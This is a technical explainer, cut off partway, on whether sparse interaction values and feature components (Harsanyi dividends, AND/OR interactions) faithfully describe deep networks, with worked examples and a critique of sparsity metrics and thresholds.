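# Sparsity of feature components as a criterion for a clear representation structure in deep networks

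## What are interaction values and feature components?

Sparsity of feature components is a criterion from explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to describe how trained models arrive at their outputs. A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through layers. Researchers can split the output, or the numbers inside one layer, into a sum of parts and tie each part to a set of words or image patches. Any network can be split this way, so the split alone reveals little. Some researchers therefore accept it as the network's "representation structure" only if it is sparse, with a few large parts and nearly all the rest close to zero. Most of this work comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and its central formula comes from the game theory of the late 1950s.

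### Masking and baseline values

The method examines one input at a time. A researcher divides the input into n input variables, such as the words of a sentence, which form the set N. For any subset S of N, the researcher keeps the variables in S, replaces the others with baseline values that stand for "no information", and runs the network on this masked input. The output is v(S). v(N) is therefore the output on the intact input, and v(∅) is the output when all variables are masked.

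The output has to be a single number, but a classifier produces a probability for each class, so Zhang's group usually takes the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)). This is 0 when p is one half and rises as p approaches 1.

The value used to represent "no information" varies with the data. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used a variable's average over the dataset for tables and photographs, zero for the pixels of handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional shapes stored as clouds of points. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, masked words in language models by replacing each word's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, with a fixed baseline embedding. For images, they replaced a patch's features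 in an early layer rather than its pixels.

A set of n variables has 2^n subsets, and an exact calculation needs the network's output for each. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked ten words or phrases per prompt and ten patches per picture, which gives 1,024 masked inputs for each prompt or picture. The other patches stayed visible. One test needed all 25 patches of a 5 × 5 grid, which would have given about 33 million masked inputs. They considered that intractable, so they merged neighbouring patches into 13 variables. Every interaction value therefore depends on how the researchers chose to divide the input.

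It also depends on the baseline, since a network may still react to a pixel that has been blacked out. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) reports that most existing masking methods fail to remove the patterns a network relies on without triggering new ones, and proposes learning baseline values that remove as many patterns as possible. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) also learned baselines, starting from each variable's average and staying close to it. They say they did this to shorten the explanation, and they note that the choice of baseline affects how sparse the result is. A finding of sparsity therefore depends on both the network and how its input is masked.

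### The AND interaction

An AND interaction measures what the variables in a set contribute together, beyond what the smaller sets inside it already contribute. Its value is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S, also known as the order of the interaction. The output for S itself enters with a plus sign, the outputs for subsets one variable smaller with a minus sign, those two variables smaller with a plus sign again, and so on down to v(∅). For a pair of variables a and b, this comes to v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅).

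Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. In a cooperative game, the worth v(S) of a coalition S is the amount its players can earn without the others. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, gives an equivalent recursive rule, in which a coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Ren, Li and colleagues applied the formula to neural networks, with input variables as the players and the network's output as the worth.

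Li and Zhang use the example sentence "he is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose that only "he", "green" and "hand" count as variables, and that v is the log odds a network gives to the reading "this person is a beginner". The outputs below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Words kept (S) | Output v(S) | Interaction value I(S) | Sum of I over S and its subsets |
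|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| he | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| green | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| hand | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| he, green | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 |
| he, hand | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35 |
| green, hand | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.5 |
| he, green, hand | 2.55 | 0 | 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.55 |

The interaction value for "green hand" is 2.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 2.0. The two words contribute 0.5 separately, and the remaining 2.0 appears only when both are present. The interaction value for all three words is 2.55 − (0.25 + 0.35 + 2.5) + (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.3) − 0 = 0. The full sentence has a high score, but combining all three words adds nothing beyond the contributions of the smaller sets. The full sentence's score corresponds to a probability of about 93 percent, which would fall to about 63 percent without the 2.0 from the pair.

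The word "he" raises the output by 0.05 whatever other words are present, so every larger set containing it has the value 0. In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) list among the formula's properties that a variable has no interaction with any other if it always adds only its own separate contribution. They also list a recursive property that makes larger sets easier to interpret. The value for three words equals the value of a pair when the third word is always present, minus the value of the pair when the third word is absent. With "he" present, the pair "green hand" has the value 2.55 − 0.25 − 0.35 + 0.05 = 2.0, the same as without it, so the value for all three words is 0.

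Interaction values can be negative. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, examined a network that classifies point clouds of motorbikes. They found that the light and the front wheel together usually raised its score, while the front wheel, back frame and middle frame together usually lowered it. Their version of the formula first subtracts v(∅) from every output, so the empty set's value is 0. Other papers keep v(∅) as the empty set's value, but the values of all other sets are the same in both versions.

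Dividends also contain more information than the better-known Shapley value, which gives each variable one score for its importance. Harsanyi showed that dividing every dividend equally among the members of its set produces the Shapley values. In the example, these are 0.05 for "he", 1.2 for "green" and 1.3 for "hand". They add up to the right total, but they don't show that "green" and "hand" act as a phrase, because two unrelated words that each strongly suggested a beginner could have received the same scores.

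### Universal matching

The last column of the table matches the second in every row. Zhang's group calls this property universal matching. For any mask, the network's output on the masked input equals the sum of the interaction values of all sets whose variables are left unmasked. If S is the set of unmasked variables, then v(S) is the sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S, including the empty set.

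*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, gives a short proof. It replaces each I(T) in the sum with its definition, then collects every term that contains one particular output v(L). These terms come from the sets T that contain L and lie inside S. If S has m more variables than L, there are "m choose j" sets T with j of those extra variables, and their terms carry the sign (−1)^j. For m of 1 or more, the signed counts add up to (1 − 1)^m, which is 0, so only v(S), with m = 0, remains.

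The sum would match the outputs v(S) exactly even if they were 2^n random numbers, because the formula only rewrites 2^n numbers as 2^n other numbers. Dehez accordingly describes the dividends as the unique solution of a system of linear equations. In their paper on symbolic concepts, Li and Zhang themselves warn that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no meaningful concept behind it. An exact match using all 2^n values is therefore no evidence about what a network has learned. A close match using only a small number of the values is informative, but experiments are needed to determine whether one exists.

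### The OR interaction

Some words have overlapping effects. Li and Zhang's paper on AND-OR interactions gives the example of a film review with the words "boring" and "disappointing", either of which is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the sentiment score is 0 with neither word, −1 with either one, and −1 with both. The AND formula assigns −1 to "boring", −1 to "disappointing" and +1 to the pair. These values add up to the correct score in each case, but the pair's positive value only corrects for counting the same complaint twice.

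An OR interaction contributes when at least one variable in its set is present. For a non-empty set S its value is

I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N∖T), summed over every subset T of S,

where N∖T is the set of all variables except those in T. The formula starts from the intact input and removes variables, while the AND formula starts from an empty input and adds them. In the review it gives 0 for each word separately and −1 for the pair, so one value does the work of three.

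OR interactions have their own version of universal matching, in which the output v(S) equals v(∅) plus the OR values of all sets that share at least one variable with S. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) proves this by the same kind of cancellation as in the AND case. The two cases are so alike because an OR interaction is an AND interaction with "masked" and "unmasked" exchanged, as Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*.

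Either formula can therefore reproduce any set of outputs exactly. Applied to the "green hand" table, the OR formula gives 0.05 for "he", 2.2 for "green", 2.3 for "hand", −2.0 for the pair, and 0 everywhere else. These values reproduce all eight outputs, as the AND values do, but their interpretation is different: "green" and "hand" are each strong evidence of a beginner, and a large correction applies whenever either is present. We cannot determine from the outputs alone which interpretation is right.

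Since a network may contain relationships of both kinds, the group now usually splits the output into two parts, v = v_AND + v_OR, and applies one formula to each. The split is a further free choice. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a small function of five variables that are each 0 or 1:

f = (x₁ and x₂ and x₃) + (x₂ and x₃) + (x₃ and x₄) + (x₄ or x₅).

Three AND interactions and one OR interaction describe it exactly. But "x₄ or x₅" equals x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ and x₅), so six AND interactions also describe it exactly. For a real network, the correct split between AND and OR interactions is not known. Researchers usually search for the split that makes the interaction values small in total, on the principle that the simplest explanation is the most credible. The sparsity they then report about the network is therefore partly something they aimed for when computing the interactions.

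### Scalar interactions and vector components

The word "component" refers to two different objects in this literature. An interaction value is a scalar attached to a set of input variables, and it describes how the output responds when a researcher masks parts of the input. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their approach from studies of individual neurons by noting that the whole network encodes an interaction, and no single neuron or circuit has to correspond to it.

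A feature component is a vector. It is part of an intermediate feature, the list of numbers that one layer computes and passes on to the next. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that earlier work had defined interactions only on a scalar output score, and extends them to high-dimensional features. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, went on to split the feature itself. They studied networks that generate pictures, and wrote the feature f at one layer as

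f = f₀ + Δf₁ + Δf₂ + … + Δf_m,

where f₀ is a baseline feature, the average over many generated images, and each Δf_k is a feature component. Every component has an action field, the set of image patches that it is supposed to generate. The components come from the OR formula, with feature vectors in place of the outputs v. The "or" now concerns what the network has to draw: if a picture needs any patch in the action field, the component has to be part of the feature.

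The sets for a scalar interaction therefore consist of parts of the input that a researcher hides, while those for a feature component consist of parts of the output that the network produces. A researcher can test a feature component Δf_k by subtracting it from the layer, running the remaining layers and looking at which patches of the picture change. An interaction value cannot be subtracted this way because it summarizes many separate runs.

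The vector work took its sparsity requirement from the scalar work. Chen, Cheng and colleagues cite the earlier papers on interactions for their definition and require most elements of the feature components to be negligible. An element here is one coordinate of one vector, whereas the scalar papers count whole sets of variables. The two counts can give different results. If every component had a few large coordinates and thousands near zero, the elements would be sparse even though no component was absent.

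## Why are dense components treated as unfaithful?

In their work on image generation, Chen, Cheng and colleagues write that dense feature components "are usually not considered as a faithful explanation" and that they usually come from chaotic noise in the feature. They support this with a test in which they put random numbers into one layer of StyleGAN, a network that generates pictures. A dense decomposition adds up to the right total just as exactly as a sparse one, so the case against it needs another basis. Across their papers, Zhang's group argues that exactness can't show that the parts are real, because an exact sum exists for any function. They also argue that a symbolic explanation should have few parts, whereas noise, which is not structure, produces a great many.

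### An exact sum exists for any function

Interaction values are the masked outputs in another form, so they match those outputs whatever the network has learned. Li and Zhang trained small networks on a dataset for inferring indoor locations from wireless signals, after giving random labels to part of it. When many labels were random, the networks' interactions carried over less well from one input to another, but each output still equalled the sum of its interaction values. An exact match therefore doesn't distinguish a network that has learned something sensible from one that has memorized mistakes.

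Exactness does not single out one decomposition either. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026), written at Berkeley independently of the Shanghai group, treats the AND decomposition as linear algebra. The AND functions form a basis for the functions of n binary variables, so every such function is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. There are infinitely many other bases. One has a building block for each mask, equal to 1 on that mask and 0 on every other, and its weights are the network's outputs. This decomposition is a lookup table, which reproduces the outputs exactly without explaining them.

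When AND and OR interactions are both available, the set of effects that fits the network's outputs is no longer unique. For ten variables, Zhang and colleagues use 2,048 interaction effects to fit 1,024 outputs, so infinitely many combinations fit exactly, and they choose among them only by preferring the sparsest.

Over time, this preference for sparsity has become part of what the group means by "faithful". In their technical note on AND-OR interactions, Li and Zhang judge an explanation's faithfulness by the exact match alone and treat conciseness as a separate aim. Ren, Gao and colleagues then made sparsity one of three properties of a faithful inference pattern, together with universal matching and recurrence across inputs of the same category. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues divides faithfulness into fidelity and conciseness. A dense decomposition that matches exactly is therefore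 faithful under the technical note's definition but not under those of the later papers.

### Why a symbolic explanation should be short

Li and Zhang base their preference for few parts on Occam's razor (preferring the simpler of two explanations) and on people's ordinary understanding of what a concept is. They contrast symbolism, the AI tradition that represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, with connectionism, which spreads knowledge over many simple connected units. They write that people who describe something in symbols like to use a small number of explicit concepts rather than "extensive fuzzy features".

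It is reasonable to want an explanation to use few components, because nobody can check 1,024 separate reasons for a film review's score, half of which may cancel the other half. But that is a limit of human readers, and a network need not be easy for people to understand. To support a claim about networks themselves, researchers have to show that a trained network's components are sparse when they could have been dense.

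A sparse result does show that a network has some regularity, whatever its internal workings. Suppose that 100 AND interactions reproduce all 1,024 outputs for an input of ten variables. Fitting an arbitrary set of outputs would take 1,024 adjustable numbers, one for each possible interaction. If the outputs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that 100 interactions could reproduce them would be zero.

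Sparse components can also be found with far fewer network runs. *Learning to Understand* (2024) studies the same calculation under its mathematical name, the Möbius transform. If only K of the 2^n coefficients are non-zero, the paper's algorithm can find them, under certain assumptions, in a number of runs proportional to K times n. With 30 variables and 100 non-zero interactions, it needs some fixed multiple of 3,000 runs instead of about a billion. The sparse representations were also up to twice as accurate as ones built from the same number of Shapley values or the related Banzhaf values. These are good reasons to look for a sparse description first, but a network without one may still have structure.

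### Noise makes interaction values dense

The link between density and meaninglessness comes from a short calculation, which Ren, Gao and colleagues give as the first of their cases where interactions are not sparse. Suppose that each masked output contains some noise, so that the researcher observes

v′(S) = v(S) + ε(S),

where the noise terms ε(S) are independent of one another and each has variance s². The interaction formula only adds and subtracts outputs, so the noise passes through it separately and adds to each interaction the amount

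I_ε(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · ε(T), summed over every subset T of S.

This sum has 2^|S| terms. A minus sign doesn't change a term's variance, and the variances of independent terms add, so I_ε(S) has variance 2^|S| · s² and standard deviation 2^(|S|/2) · s. The standard deviation is twice that of a single output for two variables, four times for four, and 32 times for ten.

A small amount of noise in the outputs can therefore make most interactions salient. Consider a network with ten input variables whose output is 2 when two particular variables are both present and 0 otherwise. It has one AND interaction with the value 2, and the other 1,023 are exactly zero. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the signal, is added to each output, and an interaction counts as salient when its absolute value exceeds 0.1, about 700 of the 1,024 interactions will be salient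 on average. Although the outputs have barely changed, a reader who saw only the list of interactions would have trouble finding the one that matters.

The dense list is still an exact decomposition, because its values, added up in the right way, give every noisy output, including the noise. The large values mostly cancel one another out. If the noise in the 1,024 interaction values were independent, the noise in their sum would have a standard deviation of 243s. But the sum is the output on the intact input, and its noise has a standard deviation of s. The objection to a dense decomposition of this kind is therefore that its parts, though they add up accurately, don't correspond to anything the network responds to.

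Noise is less clearly defined in a trained network than in the calculation. In ordinary use, a network always gives the same output for the same masked input, so the "noise" can only be variation between masks that follows no evident pattern. This variation may be meaningless or just complicated.

Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that near-zero interactions can be read as zero. An interaction value adds and subtracts an exponential number of non-zero outputs. They reason that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these almost cancelled without cancelling completely, so a value close to zero normally means that the network has no AND relationship among those variables. This supports inferring structure from sparse values. Inferring noise from dense values is a separate step, which the variance calculation doesn't establish because things other than noise may also produce density.

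The group's treatment of noise depends on that second step. Ren, Gao and colleagues use a method from Li and Zhang's technical note that allows each masked output to be shifted slightly before the interactions are computed. A search picks the shifts that make the interactions smallest in total. Ren, Gao and colleagues allow shifts of up to 4 percent of the difference between the intact and the fully masked output. In the example above, the limit would be 0.08, which is larger than most of the noise, so the search should remove most of the spurious values. However, the search cannot distinguish noise from a weak effect that the network really has, so it removes either one when doing so makes the result sparser.

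### Regular functions with dense interactions

Some functions have dense interactions and no noise at all. The simplest is an OR. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes the sky if the first patch is blue, or the second, and so on up to the m-th. Let the output be 1 if at least one of the m variables is present and 0 otherwise. Writing x_i = 1 for a variable that is present and x_i = 0 for one that is masked, the output is

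1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_m).

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every non-empty set of variables, with the coefficient +1 if the set has an odd number of members and −1 if it has an even number. These coefficients are the AND interactions. All 2^m − 1 of them have the same absolute size, so no threshold can divide them into salient and negligible. An OR of ten patches therefore has 1,023 AND interactions but only one OR interaction, with the value 1. Conversely, an AND of ten variables has one AND interaction and 1,023 OR interactions.

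Parity is a harder case because neither the AND nor the OR formula shortens it. Let the output be +1 when an odd number of variables is present and −1 when the number is even. Adding a variable to T flips the sign of both the output and the factor (−1)^(|S| − |T|) in the AND formula, so all 2^|S| terms have the same sign and none cancel. The interaction value is 2^|S| for sets of odd size and −2^|S| for sets of even size. With ten variables, the largest in magnitude is −1,024, although every output is +1 or −1. The OR values reach the same absolute sizes.

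This is the largest AND interaction possible for a function with outputs between −1 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would give the ten-variable interaction a typical size of 32, so judging by interactions makes a highly orderly function look more disordered than noise.

Ren, Gao and colleagues include parity among their exceptions and dismiss it as untypical of classification because "there are no inference patterns for classification". Yet they trained a small network, with three layers of 100 neurons, to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and it classified all 1,000 of its training sequences correctly. They then measured how steeply the network's average output fell as more of the input was masked. The exponent they used as a measure was about 0.9 to 1.5 for three language models and between 9.9 and 19.7 for the parity network.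 Their proof puts an upper limit on the number of salient interactions, but the limit grows so fast with this exponent that for the parity network it is too high to rule anything out. The network still plainly has a pattern of inference, which takes one short sentence to state but isn't made of a few ANDs.

Their list also contains a periodic function, v(S) = sin(Σ x_i), where the sum runs over the variables that are present and x_i is now a number instead of a switch. Suppose there are ten variables and each adds a quarter of a full turn. As variables are added one by one, the output cycles through 1, 0, −1 and 0. The AND interaction is 1 for a single variable, −2 for a pair, 2 for three variables, 0 for four and −32 for all ten. Of the 1,024 interactions, 768 are non-zero.

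Even the scale of the output can determine whether the interactions are sparse. Zhang and colleagues, who usually explain the log odds, note that researchers specify by hand which output they explain. Imagine a simple network that starts from even odds that a review is positive, and in which each of ten words doubles those odds. In log odds, every word adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so there are ten interactions of order one and no others. If a researcher explains the odds of the same network instead, the output with k words present is 2^k, and the AND interaction is 1 for each of the 1,024 sets, including the empty set. These values add up to the output because k words have 2^k subsets, each contributing 1.

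### Density depends on the vocabulary

These examples suggest treating AND functions as a basis for describing the network. Mathematicians far more often use a basis of parity patterns. The parity pattern for a set of variables equals +1 if an even number of them is present and −1 if an odd number is. Any function of masks is a weighted sum of these patterns, one for each set, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. The parity function has only one non-zero Fourier coefficient.

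But a single AND is as dense in this vocabulary as it could be. For each variable, x_i equals (1 − χ_i)/2, where χ_i is the parity pattern of that variable alone. The AND of m variables is the product of m such factors, which expands into 2^m terms, each with a coefficient of +1/2^m or −1/2^m. Erginbas and colleagues say they prefer the AND basis because cooperative games and other objects composed of ANDs have Fourier transforms too dense to work with.

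The table shows the number of non-zero values for each function above when it has ten variables. This number includes the output on the fully masked input if that output isn't zero.

| Function of ten variables | AND interactions | OR interactions | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AND of all ten | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| One OR of all ten | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Parity | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
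| Sine, a quarter-turn per variable | 768 | 768 | 512 |
| Ten words that each double the odds, as log odds | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| The same ten words, as odds | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Independent random outputs | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The sine function and the odds are dense in all three columns, but each has a formula of a few symbols. Trying a second and third vocabulary therefore doesn't settle whether a dense function is chaotic. For random outputs, no vocabulary chosen beforehand will help, because fewer than 1,024 building blocks can't combine into 1,024 independent random numbers, except with probability zero. This holds even if a researcher may pick the blocks from the roughly 2,000 AND and OR functions. A search for sparse interactions therefore can't create real sparsity out of random outputs if the match must be exact. If the match may be approximate, the search can produce some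 sparsity, and how much depends on the tolerance.

The vocabulary also affects how much noise distorts the weights. Any two different parity patterns agree on exactly half of all masks, so they are orthogonal, and the weight of one can be measured without interference from the rest. AND functions overlap, since the function for "green" alone equals 1 whenever the function for "green" and "hand" does. Erginbas and colleagues call this coherence and point out that it rules out the standard techniques for recovering sparse signals from a few measurements. A Fourier coefficient is a signed average of all 2^n outputs, so its noise has a variance of s²/2^n. With ten variables, its standard deviation is s/32, whereas the same noise in the outputs gives the highest-order AND interaction a standard deviation of 32s, about a thousand times larger.

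Statisticians are used to sparsity depending on the basis. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (2009) notes, in discussing the choice of basis, that wavelets, which are short localized waves, usually give sparse descriptions of signals that are smooth or have isolated spikes, such as the trace of a heartbeat. The paper assumes that the basis is fixed in advance. Without some rule like this, sparsity would mean nothing, because any function can be described with one term in a basis that includes it.

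The group fixes only part of its vocabulary in advance. Its early work used only AND interactions. When a network detects the sky through an OR of many patches, Ren, Gao and colleagues propose treating the whole OR as a single concept and removing it, after which the remaining interactions are likely to be sparse. This in effect adds a term to the vocabulary because the function was dense without it. They propose no such addition for parity, and instead call the task untypical. Yet OR and parity are formally alike, since each is dense in ANDs and can be written as a single term in a suitable vocabulary.

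The reason for choosing ANDs and ORs has to come from what trained networks do. Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute sparse interactions to tasks in which a network should still work when part of the input is hidden, and their theorems make that precise. Recognizing a dog or completing a sentence is usually such a task, but computing parity isn't, because hiding a single digit can reverse the answer. This is a sensible reason, but it limits what we can conclude from a dense result, which shows that a network's responses to masking don't fit a short list of ANDs and ORs. Possible causes include noise and a task that depends on the whole input at once.

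### Many small contributions

A network might also have dense interactions because it really does add up many small effects. Training rewards low error and doesn't require the effects behind a prediction to be few or large. In the sine example, if each of the ten variables adds 0.1 radians (about six degrees) instead of a quarter-turn, each single variable has an interaction value of about 0.1. Because the sine curve is almost straight over such small angles, each of the 45 pairs and 120 triples has a value of only about −0.001. Ignoring interactions below 5 percent of the largest, as the group's papers often do, would discard all 165. The ten remaining values add up to 0.998, but the actual output on the intact input is 0.841. Almost all of the difference comes from the discarded pairs and triples.

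In that case the sparse description would be simpler than the dense one but wrong by 19 percent. Researchers could detect the error by checking the fidelity of the shortened sum, which is why they have to test sparsity and fidelity together. That check doesn't distinguish between two sparse descriptions that both fit.

Chen, Lou and colleagues found such a case. They write that the sparsest explanation is "usually considered as the most faithful explanation", then test this view on BERT, an early language model, with a sentence from a collection of film reviews. They ran the search for sparse AND and OR interactions twice from different starting points and kept the 100 most salient interactions of each kind from each run. The two sets overlapped by only 21 percent, although the search can reach similar totals from different starts. If such a list is meant to identify what the network uses,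 the two lists can't both be complete, and their sparsity gives no reason to choose one over the other. Chen, Lou and colleagues conclude that sparsity is not enough and that interactions should also recur in other networks trained for the same task. Their result is a problem for any simple appeal to Occam's razor, which assumes that there is one simplest explanation to prefer.

In the closing discussion of their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues address the general worry that a simple representation isn't necessarily a true one. They write that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of a network's inference patterns, and that a network may encode various types of patterns. Their method "projects" those patterns onto the space of interactions. The result is "not fully equivalent to the true function" but gives a concise and intuitive view of it.

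The word "projection" suggests that some features of the network are preserved and others are lost. The full set of interaction values preserves all the information about the masked outputs, but the researcher loses some of it by dropping the small interactions. Each set of interactions also describes only the masked versions of a single sentence or picture, so it leaves out the network's behaviour on every other input. The method also has no access to how the network computes its outputs, so two networks that agree on all 1,024 masked inputs have identical interaction values on the same output scale, however differently their layers work.

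This is a fair answer to the objection, but it concedes a lot. If interactions are a projection, then a network that adds up many small effects has a poor projection, and its dense interactions are unhelpful rather than false. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim. They suggest regarding the interactions as "primitive inference patterns encoded by the ANN" (an artificial neural network), and say that interactions may serve as a fundamental explanation of such networks. The projection reply doesn't support that claim, so they need evidence beyond a short list of interactions. The evidence they offer is that many of the same interactions also appear in other inputs and other networks.

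## How is sparsity defined and measured?

A network's representation is sparse when nearly all interactions are negligible and a few are salient. This definition doesn't specify how small a negligible interaction must be or how many interactions can be salient, so researchers need a rule for which interactions to count before they can check whether the same ones appear in other inputs and networks. In practice, the group uses sorted curves, counts of interactions above a threshold, and tests of how well the largest interactions reproduce the network's outputs. These measures can give conflicting results for the same network.

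### Curves and counts

To draw the curve for one input, a researcher divides every interaction's absolute value by the largest one and sorts the results in descending order. The curve starts at 1 and, if the interactions are sparse, falls steeply and then stays near zero. Li and Zhang average these curves over the inputs in a dataset. Drawing the curve requires no threshold, and multiplying all the outputs by a constant doesn't change it. But values of 0.01 and 0.000001 look the same on a linear axis, and averaging can hide a few dense inputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues report that most strengths below their threshold fell off roughly exponentially, which is better evidence for treating them as zero than a tail that looks flat.

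To count interactions, Li and Zhang call one salient if its absolute value exceeds 5 percent of the largest value for the same input. Ren, Gao and colleagues use the same threshold for three language models, but 10 percent for a small network trained on tabular data about television news. Li and Zhang also use 10 percent to find interactions that recur across inputs, and up to 30 percent to compare networks. These thresholds are conventions, and changing them can change the count a lot. In the "green hand" example, the non-zero interaction values are 0.05 for "he", 0.2 for "green", 0.3 for "hand" and 2.0 for the pair. All four are salient at a threshold of 1 percent (0.02), three at 5 percent (0.1), and only the pair at 20 percent (0.4).

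The threshold also depends on the largest value, so one strong interaction can exclude weaker ones. Suppose the sentence also contained the word "novice", which added 5 to the output regardless of the other words present. The 5 percent threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.25, and "green" would no longer count, although its effect would still be 0.2.

A high enough threshold can make a function begin to look sparse even when the AND formula can't shorten it at all. Parity with ten variables, for example, has 1,024 AND interactions, none of which is zero. Their absolute values range from 1 to 1,024, doubling with each order. Yet only 386 of them exceed 5 percent of the largest, 176 exceed 10 percent and 56 exceed 20 percent.

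Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead set the threshold at 0.02 times the absolute difference between the output on the intact input and the output on the fully masked input, averaged over all inputs. If the "green hand" sentence were the only input, the threshold would be 0.02 × 2.55 = 0.051, and "he", at 0.05, would fall just below it. For parity, the outputs are +1 or −1, so the threshold could be at most 0.04 and all 1,024 interactions would count as salient. This is the more sensible result. However, because the threshold is the same for every input, an input whose output barely changes under masking will tend to have few salient interactions, whatever their pattern.

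Statisticians also have general indices of sparsity that need no threshold. The Hoyer index of N values is

(√N − L₁/L₂) / (√N − 1),

where L₁ is the sum of the absolute values and L₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. It equals 1 when a single value is non-zero and 0 when all have the same size. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, likewise rises as a few values account for more of the total. For the eight AND values of the "green hand" example the Hoyer index is 0.86 and the Gini index 0.79. For the OR values of the same outputs (0.05, 2.2, 2.3 and −2.0, with four zeros) they are 0.59 and 0.63. A count at 5 percent gives three salient interactions for both lists and so misses the difference.

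The group's papers discussed here appear not to use either index. Using one would make their results easier to compare, but it wouldn't determine what counts as sparse. For example, parity's AND interactions have a Hoyer index of 0.42, about midway between the extremes.

### Fidelity with few interactions

A short list of salient interactions is only useful if it still reproduces the network's outputs. Ren, Li and colleagues therefore define their objective as finding at most M interactions that minimize the squared error, summed over all 2^n masked inputs. This problem is hard to solve directly, so researchers usually keep the interactions with the largest absolute values.

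Zhang and colleagues keep the top 100 and add a constant that makes the average error zero for each input. They measure the fit with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared deviations of the outputs from their mean for each input. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and always predicting that mean gives 0.

In the three-word example, suppose we keep only the pair "green hand". The shortened sum is 2.0 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, and its R² over the eight masked inputs is 0.89. Adding a constant of 0.275 raises R² to 0.97, but the prediction is then 2.275 instead of 2.55 for the intact sentence, an error of 11 percent, and 0.275 instead of 0 for the fully masked sentence. Keeping "hand" as well brings R² to 0.99.

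R² is high here because one large jump accounts for most of the variation. Zhang and colleagues also sum the errors and the variation over all inputs before dividing, so the inputs with the most variation in output dominate the result. Checking whether the explanation holds for a particular sentence requires the errors for that sentence.

Testing the fit shows that parity only appears sparse. The 386 interactions above the 5 percent threshold all involve six or more variables, so the sum of these interactions alone is 0 whenever fewer than six variables are present, while the true output is +1 or −1. When exactly six are present, the sum is −64 and the true output is −1.

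### Sparsity of vectors

Chen, Cheng and colleagues adapt the definition because a feature component is a vector, with no single value to compare with a threshold. They choose nine patches of a generated picture and compute a component for each of the 512 subsets of these patches, which gives 512 × D numbers for a layer with D coordinates. They sort all of these numbers together by absolute value and call the components sparse if most of the numbers are close to zero.

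Pooling the elements discards which component each one came from. Suppose 10 percent of the elements are large. They might completely fill about 51 of the 512 components and leave the rest empty, so the network would build the picture from only those few. Or they might fill a tenth of every component, so the picture would need all 512. The sorted curve would be the same in both cases, but only the first fits the usual idea of a sparse explanation.

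The near-zero elements may also come from the feature itself. Chen, Cheng and colleagues compute the components from features whose value at every coordinate lies between those of the baseline feature f₀ and the actual feature f. Where f₀ and f are equal, all of these features have the same value, so the OR formula gives zero for every non-empty set of patches. If 90 percent of a layer's coordinates were at their baseline values, at least 90 percent of the elements in the components for non-empty sets would be zero, even if the remaining coordinates used every possible set of patches. The search for these features also favours small departures from the baseline, which can add more zeros.

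A better test of sparsity would compare whole components by their L2 norm, which is the length of a vector. In the example above, the norm would be either large for 51 components and zero for the others, or moderate for all 512. Chen, Cheng and colleagues rank components by this norm and use the top 30 to reconstruct the features needed for different sets of patches. They report an error of about 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the features' L2 norm.

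That percentage is hard to interpret because the error is an average per coordinate, whereas the L2 norm grows with the number of coordinates. Consider a feature with 65,536 coordinates, all equal to 1. Its L2 norm is 256. A reconstruction of all zeros would reproduce nothing, yet its average error of 1 per coordinate would be only 0.4 percent of the norm. The reported figure may reflect an excellent fit, but showing this would require a ratio of two averages or of two norms.

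### The AND-OR split

Before researchers count scalar interactions, they usually run a search that makes them sparser. Li and Zhang set out the procedure in their technical note. They divide each output between an AND part and an OR part:

v_AND(S) = ½v(S) + p(S) and v_OR(S) = ½v(S) − p(S).

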